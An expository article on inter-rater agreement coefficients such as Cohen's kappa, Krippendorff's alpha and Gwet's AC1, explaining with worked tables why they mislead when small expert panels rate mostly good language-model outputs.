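# Misleading agreement statistics in small-panel human evaluations of language models

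## How agreement between raters is measured

Inter-rater agreement is the extent to which people who independently judge the same things give them the same ratings. Studies of large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, often ask two to five experts to rate a model's outputs, then report a single number, such as Cohen's kappa, to show that the experts agree. That number depends on how the ratings are spread across the categories as well as on how often the experts matched. When nearly every output gets the same rating, kappa can be near zero even though the experts almost always matched, which statisticians call the kappa paradox. Other coefficients can stay high even if the experts never identified the same bad output. The coefficients are much older than language models, and most come from content analysis (the systematic coding of texts), psychology and psychiatry.

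### Why the panels are small, and what agreement is for

A program can check a multiple-choice answer against a key, but it is much worse at judging a page of medical advice. Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) note in *Illusions of the Gold Standard* that researchers still treat human judgment as the gold standard for long texts, especially in fields that demand expertise, such as health care and law. Yang, Ko and Woo (2026) argue in *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care* that comparing medical advice with predefined correct answers does not fully capture whether it suits the situation. Across the 71 studies they reviewed, panels generally had five members or fewer, most commonly clinicians from a single specialty.

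Cost is one likely reason that panels are small. An earlier review, *A framework for human evaluation of large language models in healthcare*, found a median of two evaluators and 22 rated outputs in studies of clinical decision support, one of the riskiest uses, compared with four evaluators in studies of patient education. The review suggests this is because people qualified to judge clinical decisions are harder and more expensive to recruit.

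Researchers also use expert ratings to evaluate LLM judges, which are language models that rate outputs in place of people. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) compared how well three experts agreed with one another to how well LLMs and crowd workers agreed with the experts. Each expert made 1,050 annotations of conversations. A misleading figure for agreement among the experts would also distort the assessment of the LLMs.

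Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, argue that an agreement figure should show that the data are interchangeable with what another set of observers would have produced from the same instructions. For this, the raters must work independently, the items should be close to a random sample of the material in question, and similar raters should be available elsewhere. *DeepSurvey-Bench* (2026) is a typical example of inferring reliability from agreement. Two doctoral students and an experienced researcher scored 40 machine-written literature surveys, their average kappa exceeded 0.80, and the paper concludes that the evaluation process is reliable. The 40 surveys were a random sample, as the inference requires, but it is harder to tell from three raters whether three others would have scored them alike.

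### Items, panels and raw agreement

An item is a single thing that raters judge, such as a model's response or one criterion of a rubric (a scoring checklist) applied to a response. The panel is the set of raters whose judgments an analyst compares. The base rate of a category, which medical writers call prevalence, is the share of all ratings that fall in that category. A ceiling exists when nearly all ratings fall in the best category or at the top of the scale, which may happen when a capable model answers easy questions.

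Raw agreement is the share of rater pairs, over all items, that gave the same rating. With two raters, this is the share of items on which they match. If a panel of three splits two to one on an item, one of the three pairs agrees, so raw agreement on that item is 0.33. If four raters on a panel of five agree and one differs, six of the ten pairs agree, so it is 0.60.

Raw agreement is easy to understand, but it includes matches that happen by chance. *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (Artstein and Poesio, 2008) explains that some matches would occur even if the raters ignored the items, and that the number of such matches varies from study to study. Two people who choose at random between "pass" and "fail" will match half the time, while two people who choose at random among three categories will match a third of the time. A raw agreement of 0.60 is therefore further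 above chance with three categories than with two.

### Correcting for chance

Most of the familiar coefficients deal with this in the same way:

coefficient = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The denominator is the most agreement possible beyond chance, and the numerator is the agreement the raters achieved beyond chance. Full agreement gives 1, chance-level agreement gives 0, and agreement below chance gives a negative value. Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, stresses that all coefficients of this form use the same observed agreement. They differ only in the chance term.

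Take 100 responses that two raters each mark as pass or fail.

| | Rater B: pass | Rater B: fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A: pass | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Rater A: fail | 5 | 45 | 50 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The raters agree on 90 of the 100 responses, so raw agreement is 0.90. Each rater passes half the responses, so the base rate of each category is 0.50.

**Cohen's kappa.** The psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed kappa in 1960 for two raters. He defined chance agreement as the agreement expected if the raters judged independently, each using every category as often as they actually did. His formula multiplies the share of items that rater A put in each category by the share that rater B put there, then adds the products. Here that is 0.5 × 0.5 for passes plus 0.5 × 0.5 for fails, or 0.50. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.80, which means the raters achieved 80% of the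 possible agreement beyond chance.

**Scott's pi.** William Scott's coefficient is five years older than kappa. Scott pooled both raters' ratings, computed one base rate per category, and took the sum of the squared base rates as chance agreement. In the balanced example, chance agreement is again 0.50, and pi equals kappa at 0.80 because the two raters use each category equally often. When they do not, pi is lower than kappa.

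**Fleiss' kappa.** Joseph Fleiss extended the calculation to several raters in 1971. He measured observed agreement over pairs of ratings and again estimated chance agreement by squaring the pooled base rates. Despite its name, the coefficient generalizes Scott's pi, and with two raters it equals pi. Pooling makes it possible to calculate the coefficient without knowing who gave which rating. In *Generative Interfaces for Language Models* (2025), for instance, three annotators judged each item, but the study drew on 428 people, so there was no fixed pair of raters to whom Cohen's formula could apply.

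Different agreement statistics share the name "kappa", which has caused lasting confusion. Artstein and Poesio trace how the name came to mean the Fleiss version in computational linguistics. They cite work by Di Eugenio and Glass in which the choice between each rater's own base rates and pooled base rates moved a result across the field's customary threshold of 0.67.

**Krippendorff's alpha** is one minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. Klaus Krippendorff, a communication scholar, developed it from 1970 onward for content analysis. For plain categories, observed disagreement is one minus raw agreement, and expected disagreement is the probability that two ratings drawn at random from all the ratings will differ. The balanced example has 200 ratings, 100 of them passes. Whichever rating is drawn first, 100 of the remaining 199 differ from it, so expected disagreement is 100/199,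 or 0.5025, and alpha is 1 − 0.10/0.5025 = 0.801. Alpha is slightly higher than pi because it corrects for small samples, and the difference vanishes as the number of ratings grows. Alpha can also be calculated when some ratings are missing, and it extends to ordered and numerical scales by weighting disagreements according to their size, as Krippendorff (2011) shows in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*.

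Two textbook examples show how much these coefficients differ. In Artstein and Poesio's example, two coders sort 100 utterances into statements and requests for information. One coder finds 30 statements and the other finds 40. In Krippendorff's example, two observers make a yes-or-no judgment on each of ten items. One observer says yes twice and the other says yes four times.

| Data | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa | Scott's pi | Krippendorff's alpha |
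|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced example, 100 items | 0.90 | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.801 |
| Utterances, 100 items | 0.70 | 0.348 | 0.341 | 0.344 |
| Yes-or-no judgments, 10 items | 0.60 | 0.091 | 0.048 | 0.095 |

The choice among the three hardly matters with a hundred items but doubles the value with ten, though none of the figures in the bottom row supports a strong conclusion.

Hayes and Krippendorff object that Cohen's formula penalizes two raters for using each category equally often. Raters with different habits get a lower chance term, and so a higher kappa for the same raw agreement. Artstein and Poesio think this objection is unfair, because observed and chance agreement come from the same ratings and do not move independently. They say the choice of coefficient depends on whether one wants to estimate chance agreement between the particular people who did the rating, as kappa does, or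 between arbitrary raters, as pi and alpha do. Pi or alpha would seem to suit a study that uses three cardiologists to represent cardiologists in general.

These chance terms may not measure chance at all. *Agreement Coefficients for Nominal Ratings*, a chapter of Gwet's handbook on inter-rater reliability, points out that Cohen's product is a probability of agreement only if the ratings are independent. Experts who know their subject and look at the same response are not independent in that sense, and the chapter argues that the product then has no particular meaning. Chance can also be understood as a rater who does not know the answer and tosses a coin. Later coefficients define chance in other ways. PABAK fixes chance agreement at one divided by the number of categories, and Gwet's AC1 uses a chance term that shrinks as ratings concentrate in one category. Specific agreement measures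 agreement on each category separately instead of giving a single overall figure.

Even in ordinary data, correcting for chance can greatly change how agreement rates compare. Mei and colleagues checked their own annotators against a consensus and found 81% agreement and a kappa of 0.51 on yes-or-no questions, and 69% agreement and a kappa of 0.52 on multiple-choice questions. The kappas are nearly equal despite the 12-point gap in raw agreement because the chance agreement implied by the kappa formula is about 0.61 for the yes-or-no questions and only about 0.35 for the multiple-choice ones.

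### Agreement, reliability and being right

Many authors use "agreement" and "reliability" interchangeably, but Pittelkow, Mönch and colleagues (2026) define them separately in *Developments in the field of reliability and agreement studies*. Agreement is the degree to which ratings are identical. Reliability is how well a measurement distinguishes between the people or objects measured, usually expressed as the share of all variation in the ratings that comes from differences between those people or objects.

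Raters can have agreement without reliability, or the reverse. Suppose two doctors pass every one of 100 responses. Their agreement is perfect, but their ratings do not distinguish between the responses, and kappa is undefined because its formula becomes zero divided by zero. Now suppose they use a five-point scale, and one doctor always scores exactly one point below the other. They never agree, yet they put the responses in the same order. *A comprehensive guide to study the agreement and reliability* of ordinal ratings describes reliability as a characteristic of a population that varies with how heterogeneous the population is. The same two doctors could therefore look reliable on answers of mixed quality and unreliable on uniformly good ones.

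Kappa has features of both agreement and reliability measures. Its name and numerator suggest agreement, but Landis and Koch (1977), in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*, describe it as directly analogous to the intraclass correlation (ICC), the standard reliability measure for numerical ratings. Agreement concerns whether a second doctor would give the next answer the same verdict, while reliability concerns whether the ratings can separate good answers from bad. According to *Experience Applying the Guidelines for Reporting Reliability and Agreement Studies*, this difference bears directly on which statistic to use.

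Neither property shows that the ratings are correct. Artstein and Poesio compare raters to witnesses of an event, who may share a prejudice and be wrong together. Something similar happened in *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), an experiment with five LLM judges, where clarifying the rubric raised the judges' agreement with one another but not with human raters. The same can happen with people. In the study of empathic communication, one of the three experts had trained with another, which could well bring their ratings closer together without making either expert more accurate.

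### The Landis and Koch labels

Most interpretations of kappa use labels that Landis and Koch introduced in 1977. They called values below zero "poor", values up to 0.20 "slight", 0.21 to 0.40 "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial", and higher values "almost perfect". By these labels, a kappa of 0.76 is "substantial", and so is the balanced example's 0.80, which is at the top of that range.

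Research on language models routinely uses these labels. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares an LLM judge with human annotations on 664 rubric items and describes 89.3% agreement and a kappa of 0.76 as "substantial". *Generative Interfaces for Language Models* cites Landis and Koch in calling its Fleiss' kappa of 0.525 "moderate".

Landis and Koch called their cut-offs "clearly arbitrary" and offered them as benchmarks for discussing one example. They did not derive them from theory or data. According to the University of York's teaching page *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, what counts as good agreement depends on how the ratings will be used. A value that is high enough for comparing two drafts of a chatbot might be far too low for approving drug advice.

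Labels such as "slight" and "almost perfect" do not carry over from one coefficient to another. Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025), in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, consider them inappropriate for AC1. Ten Hove, Jorgensen and Van der Ark (2018), in *On the Usefulness of Interrater Reliability Coefficients*, applied a range of coefficients to the same four data sets. For one, an artificial set in which four raters judge the credibility of 20 videotaped testimonies, the values ranged from 0.04 to 0.92, or from "slight" to "almost perfect".

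A milder version of the problem appears in the example for which Landis and Koch devised the scale. Two neurologists, one in Winnipeg and one in New Orleans, sorted 149 Winnipeg patients into four classes, from certain multiple sclerosis to doubtful or none. They agreed on 64 patients, or 43%. The Winnipeg neurologist put 84 patients in the "certain" class and his colleague put 44 there, so the estimate of chance agreement depends on whether it uses each rater's own base rates or pooled ones. Cohen's kappa, which uses each rater's own rates, is 0.21, or "fair", while Scott's pi, which pools them, is 0.18, or "slight".

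## Why kappa and alpha fall when nearly all ratings are the same

The two raters in the balanced example agreed on 90 of 100 responses, and their kappa was 0.80. If they then rate a better model, they may again agree on 90 of 100 responses but each pass nearly all of the responses. Their kappa will then be much lower, and can even be negative, entirely because the chance term is higher.

### The same raw agreement at different base rates

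Any such table has four counts: the responses that both raters pass, only A passes, only B passes, and both fail. The balanced example is 45/5/5/45. Changing 40 of the shared fails to shared passes gives 85/5/5/5, so each rater now passes 90 responses and fails 10.

- Raw agreement is (85 + 5) / 100 = 0.90.
- Chance agreement is 0.90 × 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82.
- Kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.08 / 0.18 = 0.44.

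Turning the last five shared fails into passes gives 90/5/5/0. Each rater passes 95 responses and fails five, but never the same five.

- Raw agreement is (90 + 0) / 100 = 0.90.
- Chance agreement is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.9025 + 0.0025 = 0.905.
- Kappa is (0.90 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) = −0.005 / 0.095 = −0.05.

| Counts | Base rate of passes | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45/5/5/45 | 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.80 |
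| 65/5/5/25 | 0.70 | 0.580 | 0.76 |
| 75/5/5/15 | 0.80 | 0.680 | 0.69 |
| 85/5/5/5 | 0.90 | 0.820 | 0.44 |
| 88/5/5/2 | 0.93 | 0.870 | 0.23 |
| 89/5/5/1 | 0.94 | 0.887 | 0.11 |
| 90/5/5/0 | 0.95 | 0.905 | −0.05 |

When both raters have the same base rate p, kappa = 1 − (1 − raw agreement) / (2p(1 − p)). The fraction is the number of observed disagreements divided by the number expected from two independent raters. In this example, the raters disagree on ten of the 100 items at every base rate. Independent raters would disagree on an average of 50 items at a base rate of 0.50, 18 at 0.90 and 9.5 at 0.95, so ten disagreements are a fifth of the expected number at 0.50 but slightly more than the expected number at 0.95.

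Kappa hardly changes until about 0.80 and then drops quickly. Near the end, a single shared fail changes kappa by 0.17. Gwet gives a similar example with 125 people and the counts 118/5/2/0. The raters agree on 94.4% of the people, yet Scott's pi is −0.03. Recent work on language models has found the same problem. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) reported a kappa of −0.11 with 78.6% exact agreement, and *Code as a Weapon* (2026) got slightly negative values of Fleiss' kappa on sets of prompts where over 99% of the consensus labels were the same.

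### Two raters of fixed accuracy

Moving counts around by hand is a little artificial. Real raters bring a certain skill to the task, and the base rate depends largely on what they have to rate. Gwet therefore models two raters whose accuracy stays the same while the material changes. Let P be the true share of good responses, and let a and b be the probabilities that raters A and B judge a response correctly. The model makes two explicit assumptions:

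- Each rater is as accurate on good responses as on bad ones.
- Given the true quality of a response, one rater's being right does not make the other more likely to be right.

It also takes for granted that every response has a true category, which is debatable for much of what experts rate.

The raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, so raw agreement is ab + (1 − a)(1 − b), which does not depend on P. Two raters who are each right 95% of the time agree on 0.9025 + 0.0025 = 90.5% of responses, regardless of how many are good.

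The next quantity is the agreement beyond chance. With two categories, raw agreement minus Cohen's chance agreement equals twice the covariance of the two ratings, if a pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0. Rater A passes a good response with probability a and a bad one with probability 1 − a, a difference of 2a − 1. For rater B the difference is 2b − 1. The ratings are linked only through the true quality of the response, which has variance P(1 − P), so their covariance is

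C = (2a − 1)(2b − 1) P(1 − P).

The denominator of kappa, one minus chance agreement, is the raw disagreement plus the agreement beyond chance. This gives

kappa = 2C / (2C + 1 − raw agreement).

If two raters are each right 95% of the time and the true base rate is 0.95, then 2C is 2 × 0.81 × 0.0475 = 0.077, the raw disagreement is 0.095, and kappa is 0.077 / (0.077 + 0.095) = 0.45.

| True share of good responses | Kappa, both raters right 95% of the time | Kappa, both raters right 99% of the time |
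|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.82 |
| 0.99 | 0.14 | 0.49 |
| 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

With more accurate raters, kappa and alpha still fall, but only once the ratings are more one-sided. Kappa is also a poor way to compare the accuracy of two panels that rated different material. Two raters who are right only 70% of the time get a kappa of 0.16 on a balanced set, while two who are right 95% of the time get 0.14 when 99% of responses are good. Gwet concludes that kappa and pi estimate chance agreement badly when the base rate is near 0 or 1.

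Still, a kappa of 0.14 is a fair description of how well the 95% raters find rare bad responses. If they judge 1,000 responses, of which ten are bad, each rater on average correctly fails 9.5 of the bad responses and wrongly fails 49.5 of the good ones. About 84% of a rater's fails are then mistakes, and the other rater also fails only about 11.5 of those 59 responses. An accuracy of 95% is not enough for finding bad responses this rare, since passing every response without reading it would be 99% accurate.

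The assumption of equal accuracy on good and bad responses matters a lot here. Many experts presumably fail a response only when they see a definite error. Suppose each expert passes 99% of good responses and catches 70% of bad ones. At a true base rate of 0.50, raw agreement is 0.78 and kappa is 0.52. At 0.95, raw agreement is 0.96 and kappa is 0.53, but at 0.99 kappa falls to 0.28. Gwet acknowledges that raw agreement also depends on the base rate without this assumption, but expects the effect to be small if the two accuracies are close. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (Shankar and Bangdiwala, 2014) plotted several coefficients for raters with equal and unequal accuracies, including a pairing of 70% and 95%. Kappa still varied with the base rate in every case.

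The assumption of independent errors is also doubtful when the experts trained together or when a response's mistakes are easy to miss. Shared errors raise both raw agreement and kappa. If all 100 responses are good and both experts wrongly fail the same five, kappa is 1.

### The two paradoxes of Feinstein and Cicchetti

The epidemiologist Alvan Feinstein and the psychologist Domenic Cicchetti described this behavior, the kappa paradox, in a pair of 1990 papers on "high agreement but low kappa". They also pointed out a second paradox, that for the same raw agreement, kappa can be higher when raters lean in opposite directions than when they lean the same way.

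Hertzberg, Xu and Haber (2006), in *Restricted Quasi-Independent Model Resolves Paradoxical Behaviors of Cohen's Kappa*, call the raters' base rates balanced if both are close to 0.5, and symmetrical if both lie on the same side of 0.5. Kappa is lowest when the base rates are symmetrical but unbalanced. Three tables with a raw agreement of 0.60 show what happens when they are not symmetrical.

| Counts | A passes | B passes | Cohen's kappa | Scott's pi |
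|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/20/20/10 | 70 | 70 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 30/20/20/30 | 50 | 50 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 30/40/0/30 | 70 | 30 | 0.31 | 0.20 |

The raters in the bottom row have different standards. A passes 40 responses that B fails, and B passes none that A fails. Yet their kappa is the highest of the three, because their chance agreement is lower. Chance agreement is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 in the top row and 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42 in the bottom row, so the observed agreement of 0.60 exceeds chance by 0.02 in the top row and by 0.18 in the bottom row.

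Part of the increase comes from the pooled base rate, which falls from 0.70 in the top row to 0.50 in the bottom row. That change alone would raise both coefficients to 0.20, even with no difference between the raters. The rest of kappa's increase, from 0.20 to 0.31, comes from Cohen's use of a separate base rate for each rater. With two categories, Cohen's chance term equals Scott's minus half the squared difference between the raters' pass rates. Here that is 0.50 − 0.16/2 = 0.42.

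Hertzberg and colleagues call it paradoxical that raters with different habits get a higher kappa, but their own argument supports the general idea. They reason that such raters are less likely to match by chance, so their matches are more likely to have another cause, and an agreement index should be higher as a result. They built a coefficient that works this way. For two pathologists who judged 118 tissue samples and put 52 and 39 of them in the milder classes, it is 0.70, compared with 0.66 for Scott's pi. Their reasoning about chance is sound, but a reader who takes a higher kappa to mean that two experts share a standard will be misled.

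When a panel passes nearly everything, differences between the raters' pass rates have only a minor effect on kappa, so the kappa paradox is the bigger concern. If raw agreement is 0.90, two raters' pass rates can differ by at most ten points, which lowers the chance term by no more than 0.005. Suppose two raters agree on a pass for 85 of 100 items and on a fail for 5. Kappa is 0.44 if each rater passes half of the other 10 items, and 0.46 if one rater passes all 10 and the other fails them.

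### When every rating is identical

Kappa is undefined when both raters pass every response, because raw agreement and chance agreement are then both 1. Freelon (2008), in *ReCal error log entry #1*, explains this to users of his online reliability calculator, who had been getting an error message in this situation. Krippendorff's alpha is also undefined, because expected disagreement is zero when nobody uses a second category. Freelon first wrote that alpha should equal 1 because there is no disagreement, but he corrected this in 2009. One researcher asked in reply whether an undefined result meant that the coding rules needed improvement.

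Tables that are almost identical to this one have very different values.

- With 99/0/0/1, where the raters share one fail, kappa is 1.
- With 99/1/0/0, where only B fails a response, kappa is 0.
- With 98/1/1/0, where each rater fails a different response, kappa is −0.01.

So whether kappa is perfect, zero, slightly negative or undefined depends on one or two ratings out of 200. Kappa is zero in the second case because one rater passes everything, which makes raw agreement and chance agreement both equal the other rater's pass rate. It would still be zero if the other rater failed only one response in a thousand.

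Kappa is undefined for a criterion if both experts pass every response on it. This complicates studies that compute kappa for each criterion of a rubric and then average the results. Leaving the criterion out removes a case of complete agreement from the average, while giving it a kappa of 1 treats it as perfectly reliable even though it never separated any two responses.

### Krippendorff's alpha has the same problem

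Alpha is subject to the same paradox as Fleiss' kappa, even though it starts from disagreement, because the two are almost equal for complete data on unordered categories. To show this, let N be the total number of ratings (items times raters) and let p be the base rate of passes.

1. Observed disagreement is one minus raw agreement for both coefficients.
2. Fleiss' kappa takes expected disagreement to be 2p(1 − p), the probability that two ratings differ if the analyst puts the first one back before drawing the second.
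3. Alpha does not put the first rating back. There are pN passes and (1 − p)N fails, so the probability of drawing one of each is 2 × pN × (1 − p)N / (N(N − 1)), or 2p(1 − p) × N/(N − 1).
4. Alpha is therefore 1 − (1 − Fleiss' kappa) × (N − 1)/N, which simplifies to

alpha = Fleiss' kappa + (1 − Fleiss' kappa) / (items × raters).

Gwet (2015), in *On Krippendorff's Alpha Coefficient*, derives an equivalent result differently. He keeps the chance term of Fleiss' kappa and shows that alpha corresponds to a slightly higher value for observed agreement. The difference shrinks as the numbers of items and raters increase.

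For the 90/5/5/0 table, Fleiss' kappa is −0.0526 and there are 200 ratings, so alpha is −0.0526 + 1.0526/200 = −0.047. Krippendorff's formula for two observers gives the same value, 1 − 199 × 10 / (190 × 10) = −0.047. It needs only the 190 passes, the ten fails and the ten mismatched responses, each of which contains one of the fails. With five raters instead of two, the correction to kappa would be even smaller.

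Feng and Zhao (2016), in *Do Not Force Agreement*, object to the correction itself. They note that, all else equal, alpha falls as the sample grows, and they describe this as punishing larger samples and rewarding smaller ones. They are right about the direction, but their claim that alpha varies "drastically" with sample size seems hard to reconcile with the formula. A table of 18/1/1/0, which has the same proportions as 90/5/5/0, gives an alpha of −0.026 with 20 responses. With 1,000 responses in those proportions, alpha is −0.052. The effect of sample size can matter with ten items, as in Krippendorff's yes-or-no example, but it explains almost none of the low values that occur when nearly all ratings are the same.

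Gwet says that both of Feinstein and Cicchetti's paradoxes apply equally to alpha. The kappa paradox clearly does, but the other applies only in part, because alpha pools the raters' base rates. In the three tables with a raw agreement of 0.60, alpha rises with Scott's pi from the top row to the middle one and then stays the same, however much the raters' standards differ. Adding categories or raters does not help much. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects*, which generalizes Fleiss' kappa to items with several labels, warns that the kappa paradox affects all measures in this family. It recommends checking a separate kappa for each category, because an overall figure may hide the problem.

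Some researchers regard the same behavior as an advantage. *What Prediction Markets Can See* (2026) used alpha to check its coding and argues that agreement which merely reflects a dominant category should count as chance. Two coders who always choose the most common rank, it explains, can match very often while alpha stays near zero. (If they truly always did so, alpha would be undefined.)

### Is the low value a defect?

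In communication research, where alpha is the usual choice, this question led to a long and rather bad-tempered argument. In *Assumptions behind Intercoder Reliability Indices*, Zhao, Liu and Deng (2012) examined 22 coefficients, counted 13 paradoxes and nine abnormalities, traced them to 24 mostly unexamined assumptions, and concluded that the field needed a new index. *Liberal-Conservative Hierachies of Reliability Estimators* (2024) reports that complaints about kappa and alpha have multiplied since then and suggests that the near consensus in favor of the two coefficients may be ending.

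Krippendorff replied to Zhao, Liu and Deng in 2013 with one of their own examples. Two doctors test the same 1,000 people for a rare disease. Each doctor diagnoses one person, but not the same one. They agree on the other 998 people, yet kappa is −0.001. Gwet (2013), in *The Paradoxes of Agreement Coefficients*, quotes Krippendorff's verdict that the test is "totally unreliable indeed". The doctors never agree that anyone has the disease, so their results are not a sound basis for treating patients.

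The 90/5/5/0 table is a milder version of this example, and Krippendorff's point still applies. The ratings are of little use for removing bad medical advice before patients see it, because each expert passed every response the other failed, so Krippendorff's verdict seems right for that purpose. It seems too harsh if the purpose is to estimate the share of responses an expert would pass, because both experts put that share at 95%.

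Gwet, who was "outraged" by the reply, argues that a measure of agreement must be high when raters agree strongly. He says that how well a test detects a rare disease is a different question that needs a different study design and a statistic such as the odds ratio. He also reverses the example, so that the disease is very common and each doctor finds just one healthy person. Kappa, pi and alpha are as low as before, which he takes as proof that the low values have little to do with the quality of the test.

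Gwet's reversed example does not prove that. Swapping pass and fail in the 90/5/5/0 table leaves kappa at −0.05 because the formula treats the two categories alike. In the reversed table, the doctors never agree on who is healthy, so Krippendorff could make the same complaint about them. The odds ratio between the two raters is no evidence of reliability either. It is (90 × 0) / (5 × 5) = 0, where 1 would mean no association. Gwet has a stronger argument that agreement and the detection of rare cases are different things, which is a good reason not to use one number for both.

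A related criticism is that kappa ignores expertise. According to *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet’s Chance Agreement Model*, two raters may give most cases the same label because they correctly recognize what those cases are, yet kappa gives them no credit for it. That is true, but the 90/5/5/0 table cannot show whether the raters were experts. Two raters who each pass 95% of responses at random, without reading them, would produce average counts of 90.25/4.75/4.75/0.25. Two experts who are each right 95% of the time would produce the same average counts if all 100 responses were good. No coefficient computed from those four counts can distinguish the two pairs, including Gwet's AC1, which would be high for both.

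Krippendorff also argues that data with little variation carry little information about reliability, and this argument is strongest here. By Feng and Zhao's account, he proposed in 2011 that researchers check whether their data contain enough information before they test reliability. In the 90/5/5/0 table, only the ten fails can show whether the raters distinguish between responses. If rater A fails five responses and rater B picks five at random, the two sets have a 77% chance of not overlapping. The lack of overlap is therefore roughly what one would expect from raters with nothing in common, but with so few fails it is weak evidence for any conclusion.

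The ratings in the 90/5/5/0 table contain too little information to demonstrate reliability, but this doesn't mean the experts are totally unreliable. Krippendorff's guide to computing alpha states that a value of zero indicates the absence of reliability, which is too strong a conclusion for this table. A careless reader could easily take its alpha of −0.05 as proof that the experts are bad at their job.

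Feng and Zhao wrote their 2016 paper in response to an article in which Krippendorff criticized Feng. The two sides disagree partly about what "intercoder reliability" means. Feng and Zhao use it to mean the ability of coders to give consistent results, whereas Krippendorff uses it to mean the ability to rely on the data. The raters in the 90/5/5/0 table were consistent on 90% of responses, but we can't rely on their list of bad ones, so each side can describe the table correctly in its own terms.

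Their more substantial objection is that chance agreement should be higher for hard tasks, because people guess more on them. Feng and Zhao cite an experiment and a simulation in which alpha's chance term fell as tasks got harder, and they conclude that it measures how skewed the ratings are rather than how much raters guess. We can't tell from the table alone whether they are right. Its chance term is 0.905, compared with 0.50 for the balanced table, but a set with few bad responses is not necessarily easy, since the rare errors may be subtle.

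The fixed-accuracy model is a better test, and it supports Feng and Zhao. Gwet notes that a rater who tosses a coin on 10% of responses and is otherwise right will be right 95% of the time. With two such raters, at least one guesses on 19% of responses and they match on half of those, so guessing produces 9.5% agreement whatever share of the responses is good. But the chance term in kappa and alpha is 0.50 when half the responses are good and 0.89 when 99% are. Whatever one thinks of the resulting coefficients, "chance agreement" is a misleading name for this term, which measures the agreement that would remain if someone shuffled each rater's verdicts among the responses.

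Feng and Zhao also report that the paradox persists in data that contain enough information by Krippendorff's own criterion. This is expected, since multiplying the table by 100, to 9,000/500/500/0, leaves kappa at −0.05. The larger sample does support stronger conclusions. Two raters who each failed 500 of 10,000 responses at random would share about 25 fails on average, but these two share none. A kappa of −0.05 on 100 responses might easily come from good experts who had almost nothing bad to find, but on 10,000 it would be strong evidence that the two experts fail responses for different reasons, even though raw agreement would still be 0.90.

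## Gwet's AC1 and other coefficients for two categories

The chance term in kappa and alpha depends on how one-sided the ratings are, which is a poor guide to how much the raters guess. Gwet designed AC1 to estimate that guessing. AC stands for "agreement coefficient". AC1 gives credit only for exact matches, while AC2 also gives credit for near misses on ordered scales.

### How Gwet derives AC1

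Gwet assumes that a match is due to chance only if at least one rater rated the item at random, and that raters do this on only an unknown share of items. In his model, a rater who knows the right category always chooses it, and a rater who doesn't know picks either category with equal probability.

Suppose the two raters who each toss a coin on 10% of responses judge 1,000 responses, all of them good. At least one rater guesses on 190 responses, which produces 95 matches by chance. Gwet would discard these 95 and calculate the rate of agreement on the remaining 905. The raters agree on 810 of them, so the true coefficient is 810/905, or 0.895.

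Nobody can see the coin tosses in a real study, so Gwet estimates how common they are from the base rate p.

1. When at least one rater tosses a coin, the two raters match with probability 1/2.
2. A pass-or-fail rating has variance p(1 − p). This is largest, at 1/4, when p is 0.5, which is the base rate that raters would produce by tossing a coin for every item.
3. Dividing the variance by its maximum gives 4p(1 − p). Gwet uses this ratio to approximate the share of items on which at least one rater tossed a coin.
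4. Chance agreement is half of that share, or 2p(1 − p).

This gives

AC1 = (raw agreement − 2p(1 − p)) / (1 − 2p(1 − p)).

The third step is weak because a set of responses of mixed quality pulls the base rate towards 0.5, just as coin tosses do. In the example, each rater passes 95% of the responses, so 4p(1 − p) is 0.19, which is exactly the share of items with a coin toss, and AC1 is 0.895. If half of the responses were bad, the raters would toss just as many coins, but p would be 0.5 and the formula would imply a coin toss on every item.

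| True share of good responses | Estimated share of items with a coin toss | AC1 | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.810 | 0.810 |
| 0.90 | 0.48 | 0.875 | 0.605 |
| 0.95 | 0.34 | 0.885 | 0.448 |
| 0.99 | 0.22 | 0.893 | 0.144 |
| 1.00 | 0.19 | 0.895 | 0 |

The correct values are 0.19 and 0.895 in every row. As the responses become more uniform, AC1 gets closer to the correct value and kappa gets further from it. Gwet shows that, within this model, AC1 is never too high if both raters guess equally often, but can be slightly too high if one guesses more often than the other.

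### More raters and more categories

For q categories, Gwet calculates the chance term by summing p(1 − p) over the categories and dividing by q − 1. With more than two raters, he pools their base rates and counts raw agreement over pairs, as Fleiss did. AC1's chance term is then (1 − Fleiss' chance term)/(q − 1), which cannot exceed 1/q.

The manual for irrCAC, Gwet's R package, includes an example in which six psychiatrists sorted 15 patients into five diagnoses. Raw agreement is 0.551. The chance term is 0.234 for Fleiss' kappa and (1 − 0.234)/4, or 0.191, for AC1. Fleiss' kappa is therefore 0.41 and AC1 is 0.44. The two are close because the psychiatrists used all five categories fairly often.

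Dividing by q − 1 makes AC1 depend on the number of categories, including those nobody uses. Hoek and Scholman, in *Evaluating discourse annotation*, describe two coders who agree on 100 of 120 items, split evenly between two categories. AC1 is 0.67. Adding a third category that neither coder chooses raises it to 0.78, while kappa stays at 0.67. This could easily happen with a five-point scale on which experts use only the top two points.

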